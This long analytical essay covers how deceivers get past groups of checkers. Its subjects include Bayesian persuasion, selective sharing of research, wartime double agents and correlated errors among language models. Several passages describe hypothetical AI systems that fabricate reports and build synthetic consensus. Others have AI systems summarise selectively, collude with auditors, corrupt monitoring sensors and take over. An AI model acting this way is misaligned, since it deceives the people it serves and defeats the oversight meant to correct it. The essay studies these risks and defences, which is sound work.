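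A group can overcome diffusion of responsibility when one member is visibly better placed to act. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, had 252 students play a game in which one player could steal from two or five others, and any victim could pay to recover everybody's money. When every victim paid the same price, each was less willing to act in the larger group. When one could act for 25 units and the others for 35, the others left it to her. At first she acted less often in the larger groups, but over repeated rounds her rate became equally high in both group sizes. The paper also describes a field experiment in which people heard someone fall from a ladder. Students were less likely to help when another person was present, but trained nurses were not.

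An institution can create such a difference by making one person responsible for the check, although she may still neglect it. Among the general public, a rival manufacturer that already owns the test equipment may run the check without being asked.

### Different messages to different people

Farrell and Gibbons's speaker could say anything, and his listeners had to judge whether he had a reason to lie. In Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011, the sender gives up some of that freedom. As *Public Bayesian Persuasion* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2020) describes, the sender commits to a publicly known rule for what to reveal in each situation before learning the facts, then sends the messages the rule requires. The receivers know the rule, so they work out what their messages imply and choose what is best for them. A firm might be committed to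 such a rule because it has published its test procedure in advance or has a reputation to protect.

Suppose that 30 of every 100 new valve designs are safe, and that a buyer approves a design if she thinks it at least 50% likely to be safe. Without any more information, she approves none of them. If the maker reveals which designs are safe, she approves those 30. The maker does best by committing to a rule under which all 30 safe designs and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones, chosen at random, get favourable reports. The buyer correctly judges that a design with a favourable report has a 50% chance of being safe, which is just enough for her, so she approves all 60, including the 30 unsafe ones.

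If a committee of three decides by majority, the maker can send each member separate reports. Each member will act on favourable reports as long as no more than 30 of those she receives concern unsafe designs, so the maker can send 90 misleading reports in total. An unsafe design needs only two votes, so 90 reports can get 45 unsafe designs approved. Including the 30 safe designs, the committee approves 75.

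If n members vote and a design needs k votes, the share approved is 0.3 + 0.3 × n/k, up to a maximum of 100%. With eleven members and a simple majority, it is 85%. In a very large electorate, it approaches 90%, because the maker sends each misleading report to only a little over half of the voters. The chance that an unsafe design is approved is 43% with one buyer, 64% with a majority of three, and nearly 86% with a majority of a very large electorate. The voting rule matters as much as the number of voters. If the vote must be unanimous, the share approved is 60%, the same as with one buyer, however many people vote. If any one of three members can approve a design alone, the maker gets all 100 approved.

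These figures assume that members don't see one another's reports and take their own at face value. If all three compare reports, the scheme fails, because safe designs always get three favourable reports and unsafe ones never do. The maker can then do no better than send everyone the same report, which brings him back to 60%.

In a committee of three, much less sharing has the same effect. Suppose only that the chair sees the secretary's report as well as her own. The secretary will vote for no more unsafe designs than safe ones. The chair can tell from his report which designs he will vote against, and among those she too will vote for no more unsafe designs than safe ones. An unsafe design needs a vote from at least one of them to pass, so at most 30 unsafe designs can pass.

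Other kinds of overlap may not protect anyone. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues studied receivers who each follow some of a sender's channels, as people read different newspapers, in *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* (2022). They proved that overlap restricts the sender only when one receiver follows every channel that another does. Otherwise, the sender can do as well as with private messages by splitting each message across several channels, so that only someone who follows the right combination can read it. The proof uses ideas from cryptography, and few real audiences would decode such messages, so the result is better evidence of what is possible than of how propaganda works.

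A sender who must address everyone at once can also exploit differences in what people want. *Persuading Voters* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2019) gives an example with three voters and a candidate who holds one of three positions, each equally likely. Each position is worth +1 to a different voter and −1 to the other two. The rival candidate is worth −¼ to everyone. If the voters learn nothing, they all choose the rival, since the candidate is worth −⅓ to each on average. If they learn the candidate's position, two of the three still choose the rival. But if a lobbyist always truthfully and publicly announces one position the candidate does *not* hold, the two voters whose preferred positions haven't been ruled out each have an even chance of getting what they want. They both vote for the candidate, who therefore always wins. If any one of these voters decided alone, the lobbyist could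 get the candidate elected at most 89% of the time.

Farrell and Gibbons found that conflicting interests in an audience can keep a speaker honest. Here, such conflicts help a sender who never says anything false, though he may find it hard to choose what to say. Castiglioni and colleagues show that a sender can efficiently compute the best private messages for a majority vote, but that finding even roughly the best public message is, in general, computationally intractable.

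The members of the valve committee might also consider when their votes matter. A member's vote decides the outcome only if one of her colleagues votes yes and the other votes no. Under the maker's scheme, this happens only when the design is unsafe, because safe designs get three favourable reports. A member with a favourable report should therefore vote no, and the scheme fails.

But a maker who expects such reasoning can exploit it. He can send favourable reports to all three members when a design is unsafe, and to only two when it is safe. A member's vote then decides the outcome only when the design is safe, so a member who thinks only about those cases votes yes, and the committee approves everything. This depends on her being willing to vote for a design she knows is probably unsafe, as long as it would have passed without her. A member who disliked putting her name to such a design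 would refuse.

### Passing on only the convenient results

A deceiver may not need to produce any messages of his own. In 1954, the American tobacco companies' research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised the studies favourable to smoking and questioned the rest. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner model this tactic, which they call selective sharing, in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018).

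In the model by Weatherall and colleagues, an established treatment works half the time. A new one is slightly better, but at first nobody knows whether it is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, scientists try the treatment they favour on a fixed number of patients, share the results with some or all of their colleagues, and revise their opinions by the rules of probability. Policy makers do no research. They start out sceptical of the new treatment and hear directly from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result and forwards to the policy makers only those in which the new treatment did badly. Although all the results are genuine and all the scientists are honest, the policy makers can become nearly certain that the new treatment is worse while the scientists become more than 99% sure that it is better.

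An example shows how the propagandist can win. Suppose the new treatment succeeds 55% of the time and each study has ten patients. By chance, about 26% of studies will show more failures than successes, and the propagandist forwards only these. They have on average three more failures than successes, while an average study has one more success than failure, so each forwarded study offsets about three average ones. If 20 scientists are testing the treatment, he has about five such studies to forward in every round. A policy maker must then hear directly from at least 16 of the 20 scientists even to drift towards the truth.

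Adding scientists to a field can make policy makers easier to mislead. If a policy maker listens to ten scientists and there are only ten in the field, her beliefs tend towards the truth. If there are 20, she still hears from ten, but the propagandist has twice as many misleading results to send her, and her beliefs tend towards the falsehood. Weatherall and colleagues found this in their simulations often, but not always, because the size of the field also affects how quickly scientists agree. The number of policy makers makes no difference, since the same forwarded results mislead all of them in the same direction.

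Part of the propagandist's influence comes from repetition, because a policy maker may hear about the same study from both him and the scientist. If she recognised the repeats, nine scientists out of 20 would be enough to keep her moving towards the truth. Larger studies also give him fewer misleading results to use. About 13% of studies with 100 patients mislead, compared with fewer than one in a thousand studies with 1,000 patients. Larger effects help too. Only about 5% of ten-patient studies show more failures than successes for a treatment that works 70% of the time. If research money is limited, a few large studies give a propagandist fewer misleading results to use than many small ones.

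Weatherall and colleagues also let the propagandist run his own honest studies and publish only the convenient ones. His best strategy is to make each study as small as possible. In this version, more independent scientists always help the policy makers, because the propagandist no longer uses their results. A journalist with no wish to mislead can cause some of the same harm by reporting one result from each side in every round. The policy makers still approach the truth, but much more slowly than if they saw every result.

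The simulations show that selective sharing can work, but they don't show that it delayed action on smoking. Weatherall and colleagues acknowledge that smoking was part of the culture and that tobacco companies gave money to politicians. They rely on historical research to claim that the tactic mattered.

The model also assumes that policy makers mistakenly treat the forwarded results as a random sample. The voters in Bayesian persuasion know the sender's rule, and a policy maker who knew the propagandist's rule could learn from what he leaves out. If she knows that 20 scientists reported this year and he has sent her five studies, she can infer that the other 15 did not suit him. A government agency can ask for a list of every study, but a newspaper reader seldom knows how many studies there were.

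## The view that a capable AI system changes the answer

The tobacco companies posted their pamphlet to doctors who also read other things. An AI assistant that summarises the news, sorts incoming mail and answers questions could more easily pass on only the convenient findings, because its users rely on it to choose what they read. Some writers on AI risk therefore argue that the safeguards of large groups may work against human liars but would fail against a capable AI system. An institution may have separate sources, many channels and people paid to check, but one AI system could be involved in the work of all of them.

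*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, posted on the forum LessWrong in January 2026, sets out this argument in detail. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The post considers systems that outperform people at every remote job and make AI research a hundred times faster. It assumes that such a system wants people to believe particular falsehoods, that different systems work together, and that nobody has taken precautions. These assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, and the conclusions depend on them.

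### A politician, her adviser and one AI

In the post's example, an AI system tries to convince a busy politician that her longtime adviser is secretly undermining her. It tells her so in its usual helpful tone. Over the next month, her chief of staff remarks that the adviser has hardly been at work and has left much of his job to his own AI. She reads a think tank report, fabricated by the AI, with graphs showing that his foreign policy advice has been consistently bad. Her inbox fills with constituent emails demanding action on the issue he told her to ignore. Some are real and some synthetic, and algorithms have amplified them all. When she asks the AI for evidence in his favour, it shows her the weakest it can find. By then six other sources have supported the accusation, all of which trace back in some way to the same AI.

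Suppose she initially puts the chance that the adviser is disloyal at 5%, and treats each source as four times as likely to speak against him if he is disloyal as if he is loyal. Six independent sources would raise her estimate to 99.5%. If the six amount to a single source, her estimate should be 17%. If the AI would have arranged all six whether or not he was loyal, which is a synthetic consensus, their agreement isn't evidence either way and her estimate should stay at 5%. If she reaches 99.5% in either of these last two cases, her only mistake is about where the sources came from.

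The AI can do this because it has earned her trust by being useful. It once warned her about an infrastructure bill, and she ignored the warning. Her state then spent $40 million on emergency repairs, her approval rating collapsed, and the AI spent hours helping her recover. The post argues that AI persuasion is unlike a salesman's pitch because believing the AI will usually be in the listener's interest. Mercier's open vigilance would not protect her, because as far as she can tell, the AI knows its subject and has no reason to mislead her.

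A reliable AI can also hide a lie among true statements. If the politician has time to check one surprising claim in twenty against evidence the AI doesn't control, and picks at random, she has a 95% chance of missing a single lie. If the AI told thirty lies, she would have a 79% chance of catching at least one. An AI that lies rarely is therefore less likely to be caught and keeps a better reputation. The politician would do much better to check only the claims that might lead her to do something drastic, such as dismissing an adviser. According to the post, she would probably feel very uncertain when facing such a decision and turn to the AI, her most capable adviser.

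The AI also selects and summarises what the politician reads. The adviser may publish a rebuttal, but the AI can leave it out or summarise it uncharitably, often without saying anything false. Weatherall and colleagues' propagandist had less power, because the policy makers also heard from some scientists directly, whereas someone who reads science only through an assistant does not. Someone harmed by the lie could still walk into the politician's office and insist on talking to her, but according to the post, she would probably weigh what he says as one argument against many.

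Her staff and constituents use the AI too, so the people who might have corrected her believe the same story. If 45 of the boiler company's fifty observers learn about returned valves only from an assistant that leaves out the leaks, the chance that someone exposes the false safety report falls from 92% to 23%. An AI that talks to people separately also avoids the pressure to be honest that Farrell and Gibbons found in public speech. The post concedes that mass persuasion would be harder for copies of an AI without a shared memory, though they could coordinate through shared documents.

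Politicians who distrust the AI will work more slowly than rivals who trust it and, according to the post, are likely to lose to them. Avoiding AI altogether would be hard anyway, because a politician couldn't tell which memos, web pages and videos it had shaped. But this part of the argument depends on how much checking would slow her down, which the post doesn't estimate. Companies accept some delay from auditors, but few would survive if every decision took twice as long as a competitor's.

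The post has better evidence that officials will rely on AI. In January 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that leading AI models would very soon be on every Pentagon network, classified or not. A reader's comment adds the case of a British police force that banned Israeli fans from a football match. An AI system had made up an earlier visit by the fans' team, and the force used it as evidence for the ban. This was an error rather than a deception, and it came to light only after the force had acted on it.

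### Earlier scenarios

Parts of the argument appeared earlier, in 2020, when Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write the AI forecast *AI 2027*, worried about people using AI to persuade one another. He imagined AI tools with no goals of their own, including software that works out which propaganda suits which audience, chatbots that argue for a cause, and coaches that advise human persuaders. He expected the tools to improve gradually and defences to improve too, so societies would become somewhat but not massively worse at working out what is true.

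Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a different danger in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). In his story, AI systems run factories, manage investments and design weapons that people no longer understand, so people judge the systems by their results. Some early results are fraudulent. The system running a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city but corrupt the communications so that everything looks fine. People respond sensibly by penalising the systems for any fraud discovered later, auditing the auditors, and installing so many cameras that corrupting one achieves nothing.

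Jones's Lemma would recommend much the same defences, and for a while they work. But machines come to build the cameras, maintain the communications and carry out the audits. To find out whether a factory makes widgets or weapons, people have to ask another AI. Some AI investigators report no problem. Others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in a way people would understand. Because their warning comes in every case, it is as uninformative as a raised hand among the nine directors, and people stop responding to it. Eventually the systems seize the sensors, and the reports go on showing good news. Training rewarded the systems for making sure that nobody ever reported trouble, and faking the reports achieves that, so no system had to plan this from the start.

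Christiano doesn't think this is the most likely future. In the story, alignment is harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse than he expects, and he puts it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. The story also centres on a world that goes from somewhat strange to unrecognisable in about three years. He guesses the change will take between three and thirty years, and thinks a slower change would be significantly less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems.

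Holden Karnofsky estimated in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that the copies would coordinate against humanity. They might trick people into renting servers for them, or pretend to work hard for a company while using its machines for their own purposes. The second trick would have to fool only the people who monitor one company's computers. Karnofsky was writing about a literal takeover, in which deception mainly gives the systems time to gather resources.

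### Biased advisers are nothing new

A commenter on the LessWrong post objects that politicians have always taken advice from experts who are not entirely trustworthy. Technical advisers often exaggerate the threats in their own field, and some have political biases. The commenter considers them quite influential but not extremely persuasive, and says democracies have survived them. The commenter expects AI advisers to cause problems of roughly the same size unless leaders have to defer to them massively. That could happen if leaders stopped understanding the issues, even with help from advisers who disagree, and if the simple default choices became catastrophic.

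The post's reply is that human advisers have done limited damage because one adviser could seldom influence many other decision makers, and because the leader still did most of the thinking about whether the adviser was right, what the adviser stood to gain and what his critics said. An AI that acts as both adviser and executive assistant would reach more people and take over some of that thinking.

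The first of these differences matters even if the AI misleads people less often than human experts do. Suppose ten ministers each rely on a different expert, and each expert misleads his minister on 30% of questions. If the experts err independently, most of the cabinet is misled on about 5% of questions. If all ten switch to one AI that misleads them on 10% of questions, each minister is misled less often, but most of the cabinet is misled about twice as often, because the AI misleads all ten at once. Human experts share some errors too, because they attend the same universities and read the same journals, so the real contrast is probably smaller.

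The commenter eventually agreed that people would be strongly tempted to defer to systems as capable as those in the post, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for this. In the commenter's view, the problem is that people will defer to the AI on every strategic question because it is competent. The author had already said that the AI might not need to be especially good at persuasion.

The distinction between persuasion and deference affects what counts as evidence. An experiment that measures how far an AI's arguments shift opinions is weak evidence of how often an official will overrule a system that has been right for a year. The distinction also affects the remedy, since teaching people to spot manipulative arguments won't help if they trust the AI without hearing an argument. A leader who defers to a competent system is also exposed to its mistakes as well as its lies.

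### Restrictions and rival systems

The same commenter suspects that developers will restrict what their models say on the very biggest questions, such as whether AI systems are misaligned or conscious. The author agrees, but isn't confident that the restrictions would work well enough, and thinks that many smaller decisions could add up to a catastrophe. Developers are unlikely to have a rule about a politician's adviser, for example. Restrictions also let the developer control what every copy says on a subject, so a user who gets the same answer from three copies has learned nothing from the second and third.

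Competition between AI systems is a more promising defence and, according to the post, a possible reason for hope. If the politician trusts two systems equally, one might expose the other's lie. To do so, it has to see the relevant evidence, report what it finds and convince her. If the chances of these steps are 80%, 50% and 50%, one rival exposes the lie 20% of the time, and at least one of three independent rivals does so 49% of the time. But rivals trained on similar data may miss the same things, and they might collude.

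It is also unclear what the politician would do if two systems argued in front of her. According to the post, she might believe the honest one, but she might also distrust both, pick a favourite, or dismiss the dispute as the sort of mistake these systems sometimes make. Researchers are studying AI debate, in which systems argue against each other to help a human judge decide which is right. The post describes this approach as somewhat promising but not foolproof.

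Karnofsky is more pessimistic about rivals. He argues that a balance of power among the companies and governments that use AI systems won't help if those systems have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate against them. He is right about that case, but whether the systems would coordinate is disputed. If they wouldn't, each additional rival is another observer the liar has to deceive.

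Several precautions in the LessWrong post are meant to keep it that way. Governments could avoid large shared memory banks, so that copies of an AI can't easily coordinate. They could also place rival systems where they can catch one another's lies. Outside researchers could test models for honesty and publicise the failures, and developers could offer an AI a reward for reporting its own lies. The author thinks these measures might help somewhat, but doubts that people would have them ready in time if AI progressed quickly.

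### Whether institutions would adapt

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, reject many of the assumptions behind these scenarios. They expect AI to spread through important work over decades, as electricity did. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up at most 3.5% of working hours. They also argue that organisations will give a system important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. They treat deception by AI as an engineering problem, and note that advances in AI both enable deception and help people detect it. Inspectors can examine the inside of an AI system, which they can't do with a human suspect. Existing safeguards, such as financial controls and safety regulations, provide further protection.

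The AI Futures Project replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that the most eager users, including politicians and their staff, determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. Many professionals have adopted AI on their own, often against company policy, so an institution's caution may not slow them much.

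Narayanan and Kapoor's requirement that an AI first perform well on smaller tasks would stop a careless system, but a system waiting for a later chance to deceive would pass every test and gain trust by doing so. Protection against such a system depends heavily on inspecting its internals, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the value of inspection depends on developers' design choices and investment in the methods.

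Narayanan and Kapoor have better evidence than the LessWrong post on whether cautious users fall behind. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was known for caution and became the leader in safety, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They contrast this with social media, where people can't easily trace harm to a particular product and competition has not rewarded safety. A deceptive AI adviser seems closer to social media, because a politician who wrongly dismisses a loyal adviser may never learn of the mistake, whereas a crash happens at a known time and place.

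Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 462* that AI systems have since proved more persuasive than expert humans on policy questions and charitable donations, though Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out that people often give to charity voluntarily. Even if their prediction is correct, the politician could still be deceived, because she believes she is acting in her own interest when she follows the best adviser she has.

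Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes a possible future where "much better ads are soon met by much better immune responses". She also argues that intelligence may not be an overwhelming advantage. An AI system may have no property, vote or legal standing, and people may distrust it and will have AI tools of their own. She compares AI systems to corporations, which are far more capable than any individual and pursue goals that differ from the public's. Corporations cause real problems, but organised groups of people have so far kept those problems under some control. However, a corporation needs employees, who sometimes disclose what it is doing, whereas an AI might be able to use copies of itself as accomplices.

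The public's immune response also depends on someone noticing the deception. Email users could help improve spam filters because they could see the spam, but people can't learn from a lie that goes undiscovered. However, an AI would have to tell many lies to deceive a whole government. If each lie has a 1% chance of being discovered, independently of the others, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 will be. That discovery would warn the public, provided that people recognised the lie as deliberate and did not dismiss it as another AI mistake.

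The AI Futures Project doubts that ordinary safeguards would be enough even then. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens and compares these safeguards to a good password, which stops common criminals but not the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. It would rather make sure that such an AI has no wish to harm people. The comparison assumes that the AI would be far more capable than its opponents. Narayanan and Kapoor deny this because they expect people with AI tools to keep up.

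### The factual questions

Nobody can yet measure how capable future AI systems will be or whether people with AI tools will keep up with them. But the two sides also disagree about questions for which there is already evidence, or could be soon.

The answer depends partly on how much of what officials and voters read passes through the same few AI systems, and whether people notice when apparently separate sources have a common origin. It also depends on how often institutions check important claims against evidence the source doesn't control, and whether they check less once the source has a good record. The politician's case also depends on how few people a deceiver has to fool, how long the lie has to last, and whether AI copies can replace the human accomplices who might expose it.

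How well rival AI systems can guard against deception depends on whether models from different companies make the same mistakes, and whether they would report or cover up each other's lies. For the public, the sides disagree about how much AI-written messages can persuade people who have something to lose by believing them. For leaders, the more useful measure may be how often they overrule an AI adviser that is usually right, and whether they do so when it is wrong.

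## Whether the sources people compare are independent

The politician in the LessWrong post counted one source as six. Intelligence services have made similar mistakes with human sources, and people who rely on a few AI systems may make them more often.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose a claim starts at odds of 1 to 100, or about 1% likely, and each source is three times as likely to support the claim if it is true as if it is false. Each independent source that supports the claim then triples its odds. Five such sources multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, which brings them to 243 to 100 and makes the claim about 71% likely. Five copies of one source triple the odds only once, to 3 to 100, which makes the claim about 3% likely.

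Even a small chance that sources copied each other can greatly weaken the evidence from their agreement. Suppose each source supports a claim 60% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Five independent sources would all support a false claim about once in 3,000 cases. But if there is a 1% chance that all five are copies of one source, copying alone would make them all support a false claim about once in 500 cases. Their agreement then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 36 instead of 243. If the odds were 100 to 1 against the claim beforehand, it is now only 26% likely, and a sixth source that agreed would lower this to 20%. This happens because independent sources would usually include at least one that didn't support the claim, even if it were true, so each additional source that agrees makes copying more likely.

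When a group averages its members' judgments, their separate errors tend to cancel but their shared errors remain. Let r be the correlation between any two observers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. By a standard formula from survey statistics, the average of n observers' judgments is as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. If r is 0.2, 100 observers are equivalent to about five independent observers, and so are a million, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/r.

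The correlations between pairs of sources do not determine how often the whole group is wrong together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this in general, and a small example shows why. Three inspectors are each wrong half the time, and knowing whether one has erred does not help predict whether another has. If knowing about two of them does not help predict the third either, all three are wrong 12.5% of the time. But if the number of inspectors who err is always even, they are never all wrong, and if it is always odd, they are all wrong 25% of the time.

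A liar may also control the channel everyone relies on. If he controls it with probability c, and nobody can detect the lie when he does, the chance of detection can't exceed 1 − c, however many observers there are. The fifty observers who each had a 5% chance of exposing a lie had a 92% chance together. If the liar has a 20% chance of controlling their only channel, that chance falls to 74%, and an unlimited number of observers would raise it only to 80%. A second channel, which he also has a 20% chance of controlling, would raise the limit to 96%, but only if gaining control of one doesn't help him control the other.

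### German spies in wartime Britain

During the Second World War, German intelligence had many spies in Britain, so it seemed to have many channels of information there. MI5, the British security service, caught the spies and made some of them send false reports to Germany, an operation called the Double-Cross system. Masterman, who helped direct it, claims in his official report, *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, that Britain "actively ran and controlled the German espionage system".

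According to HistoryNet, Masterman began to suspect in early 1941 that Germany had no uncontrolled agents left in Britain, but the British were not convinced until July 1942. Their best evidence was German intelligence reports that they had intercepted and decoded. MI5's *World War II* adds that captured German records later confirmed this conclusion. Of some 115 agents sent against Britain, the British had missed only one, who killed himself before they could catch him.

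The British captures of German agents had common causes. British codebreakers read German messages about the agents, and captured agents gave information about others, which made the remaining agents easier to catch. A German officer who assumed that each agent's risk of capture was independent would have had good reason to trust his agents as a group. On that assumption, if each of 115 agents had even a 10% chance of staying free, the chance that the British would catch them all was about one in 180,000.

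In 1944 the Allies planned to land in Normandy. In Operation Fortitude, they used their double agents to lead Germany to expect the main attack at the Pas de Calais, where the English Channel is narrowest. Allied planners estimated that if the Germans recognised Normandy as the main attack and marched at once, they could gather 31 divisions there within a month, nine of them armoured. The Allies could not have landed troops that fast, according to HistoryNet.

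In Fortitude South, the part of the plan that concerned Calais, the Allies invented an army in south-east England. The most important double agent was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom the British called Garbo. He claimed to have more than twenty informants around Britain, all of them imaginary. The Federation of American Scientists' *Fortitude South* describes how the Allies also used false radio signals to suggest that an army was forming in Kent. A German analyst could compare a report from one of Garbo's informants with another agent's report and with the radio traffic, and find that they agreed, because the same Allied organisation had planned all of it.

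The deception kept working after the landings, when Garbo told the Germans that Normandy was a diversion. Four weeks after the invasion began, MI5 reported to Churchill that Germany had halted or recalled divisions meant for Normandy because it still feared an attack at the Pas de Calais. Field Marshal von Rundstedt, the German commander in the west, cited Garbo's reports, and Berlin awarded Garbo the Iron Cross.

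MI5 was describing its own success, but the decoded messages support its account. The agents' contribution is harder to judge, because German commanders already had reason to expect an attack at the narrowest crossing, so Fortitude mostly had to maintain that belief, and false radio signals also helped. Jones's Lemma would predict the deception's success, since the Allies controlled most of what the Germans could observe. Aerial photographs might have exposed the imaginary army, but Allied fighters kept most German reconnaissance aircraft away. The British, by contrast, could check whether the Germans believed them by reading German messages, which the Germans had no reason to fake because they thought the messages were secret.

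### Curveball

Sources can share errors even when no single deceiver controls them. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had mobile plants for making biological weapons. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell described the plants to the United Nations Security Council and cited four human sources. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq the following month, and investigators never found any such plants.

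President George W. Bush appointed a commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, to find out what had gone wrong. It reported in 2005 that nearly all the information about the plants came from one man, an Iraqi refugee in Germany codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. German intelligence questioned him and passed his statements to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost a hundred reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. Because these reports all came from the same man, they could show whether his story was consistent but could not corroborate it.

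The other sources added little. One was an Iraqi defector whom an exile group, the Iraqi National Congress, had introduced to the agency. In May 2002 the agency issued a notice that he was a fabricator, but it did not withdraw his report, and analysts used it again that autumn. In October 2003 another source contradicted his own earlier account. Analysts also had satellite photographs, which Curveball could not influence. These showed a wall across the route that the mobile plants would have taken at one site he described, but the analysts dismissed the wall as Iraqi concealment.

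According to the commission, repetition in the daily intelligence briefings for the president and other senior officials gave an impression of "many corroborating reports where in fact there were very few sources". A president who read about the plants on ten mornings might easily have felt surer than after reading about them once, even without any new evidence.

Curveball and the defector do not seem to have been working together. The CIA investigated after the war and concluded that the Iraqi National Congress had not influenced Curveball. But sources can share errors without meeting. Exiles who wanted asylum or hoped for an invasion had similar reasons to tell Western officials about secret weapons, and analysts who already expected to find mobile plants were likely to notice stories that mentioned them. Suppose officials interview 200 exiles, and one in fifty would invent such a plant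 or repeat a rumour of one. About four will then describe a plant even if none exists. How strongly four accounts support the claim therefore depends on how many people the officials interviewed, and the tobacco companies' readers also lacked that kind of number.

German intelligence would have learned little by questioning more of its agents in Britain, because the British would have written the answers. US intelligence was already able to ask useful questions, such as how many of the reports came from the same man and whether anyone had stopped trusting the others, and it could have learned a good deal from the answers.

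### Whether different AI models make the same mistakes

A politician who distrusts one AI system can ask a second from a rival company. Since 2025, researchers have tested how much the second system helps, mainly by giving many language models questions with known answers and examining the questions they get wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these studies, used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one covering 71 models and the other 349. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Chen gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three studies found that models share far more errors than they would if they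 erred independently.

| Study | What happened | How often | How often expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 71 models | Two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer | 60% | 33% if they chose at random |
| Kim and colleagues, 349 models | Two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer | 42% | 13% if they chose at random |
| Kohli, 9 models | A unanimous answer was wrong | 9.1% | 0.02% if errors were independent |
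| Chen, 67 models | Every model was wrong | 5.2% | 2.3%, judging by how pairs of models err |

In Kohli's main test, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth no more than 2.6 independent ones. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more similar.

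These figures need some caution. Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with most of 100 human annotators, and some of the sentences were ambiguous. But even on the items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent ones. Chen's 5.2% is 17 problems out of 330, and a mistake in an answer key would also look like an error that every model shared. The results also depend on the question format. At least one of 67 models was right on each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, but with that many models and only a few options, some can be right by guessing. When Chen asked such questions without the options, all the models failed on 12.7% of them.

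People also share errors, since a tempting wrong answer attracts many of them, but the evidence suggests that they differ from one another more than models do. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth between four and six independent ones. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) measured how much two readers agreed beyond a baseline. Two people scored 0.04, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, which come from rival companies, scored 0.20. GPT-5.4 scored 0.27 with itself when it answered the same prompt twice. These scores measure agreement and not error, but asking a rival company's model seems to have added little more variety than asking the same model again.

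*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. Better models may therefore be worse checks on one another in this respect, but they also make fewer mistakes, so a deceiver may have fewer shared errors to exploit.

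*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a formula that combines the effects of accuracy and similarity. If two checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, both accept the same false claim with probability p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)). For example, if each accepts 20% of false claims and r is 0.36, 9.8% of false claims get past both. Replacing one checker with an equally accurate but less similar one, so that r falls to 0.26, lowers this to 8.2%. Replacing it instead with one that accepts only 10% of false claims, with r still 0.36, lowers it to 6.3%.

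Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in practice when they tested 15 models from five families. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but it lowered the share of false claims that pairs jointly accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. These figures come from reading the models' verdicts in their internal activity. With a second method of reading them, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. A politician choosing a second AI system should therefore care more about its accuracy than about which company made it.

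They also propose a way to find shared errors without knowing the right answers. A checker asks two models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. Depending on the test, this method found 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted in writing. It misses every case in which both models accept the falsehood and reject the truth, which is how a competent liar would answer.

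Shared mistakes are particularly harmful to groups that vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 91%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98%, but a user who didn't already know the answer had no way to tell which model to believe. The one-detector argument would apply here only if the dissenting model could show evidence, such as the text of the law.

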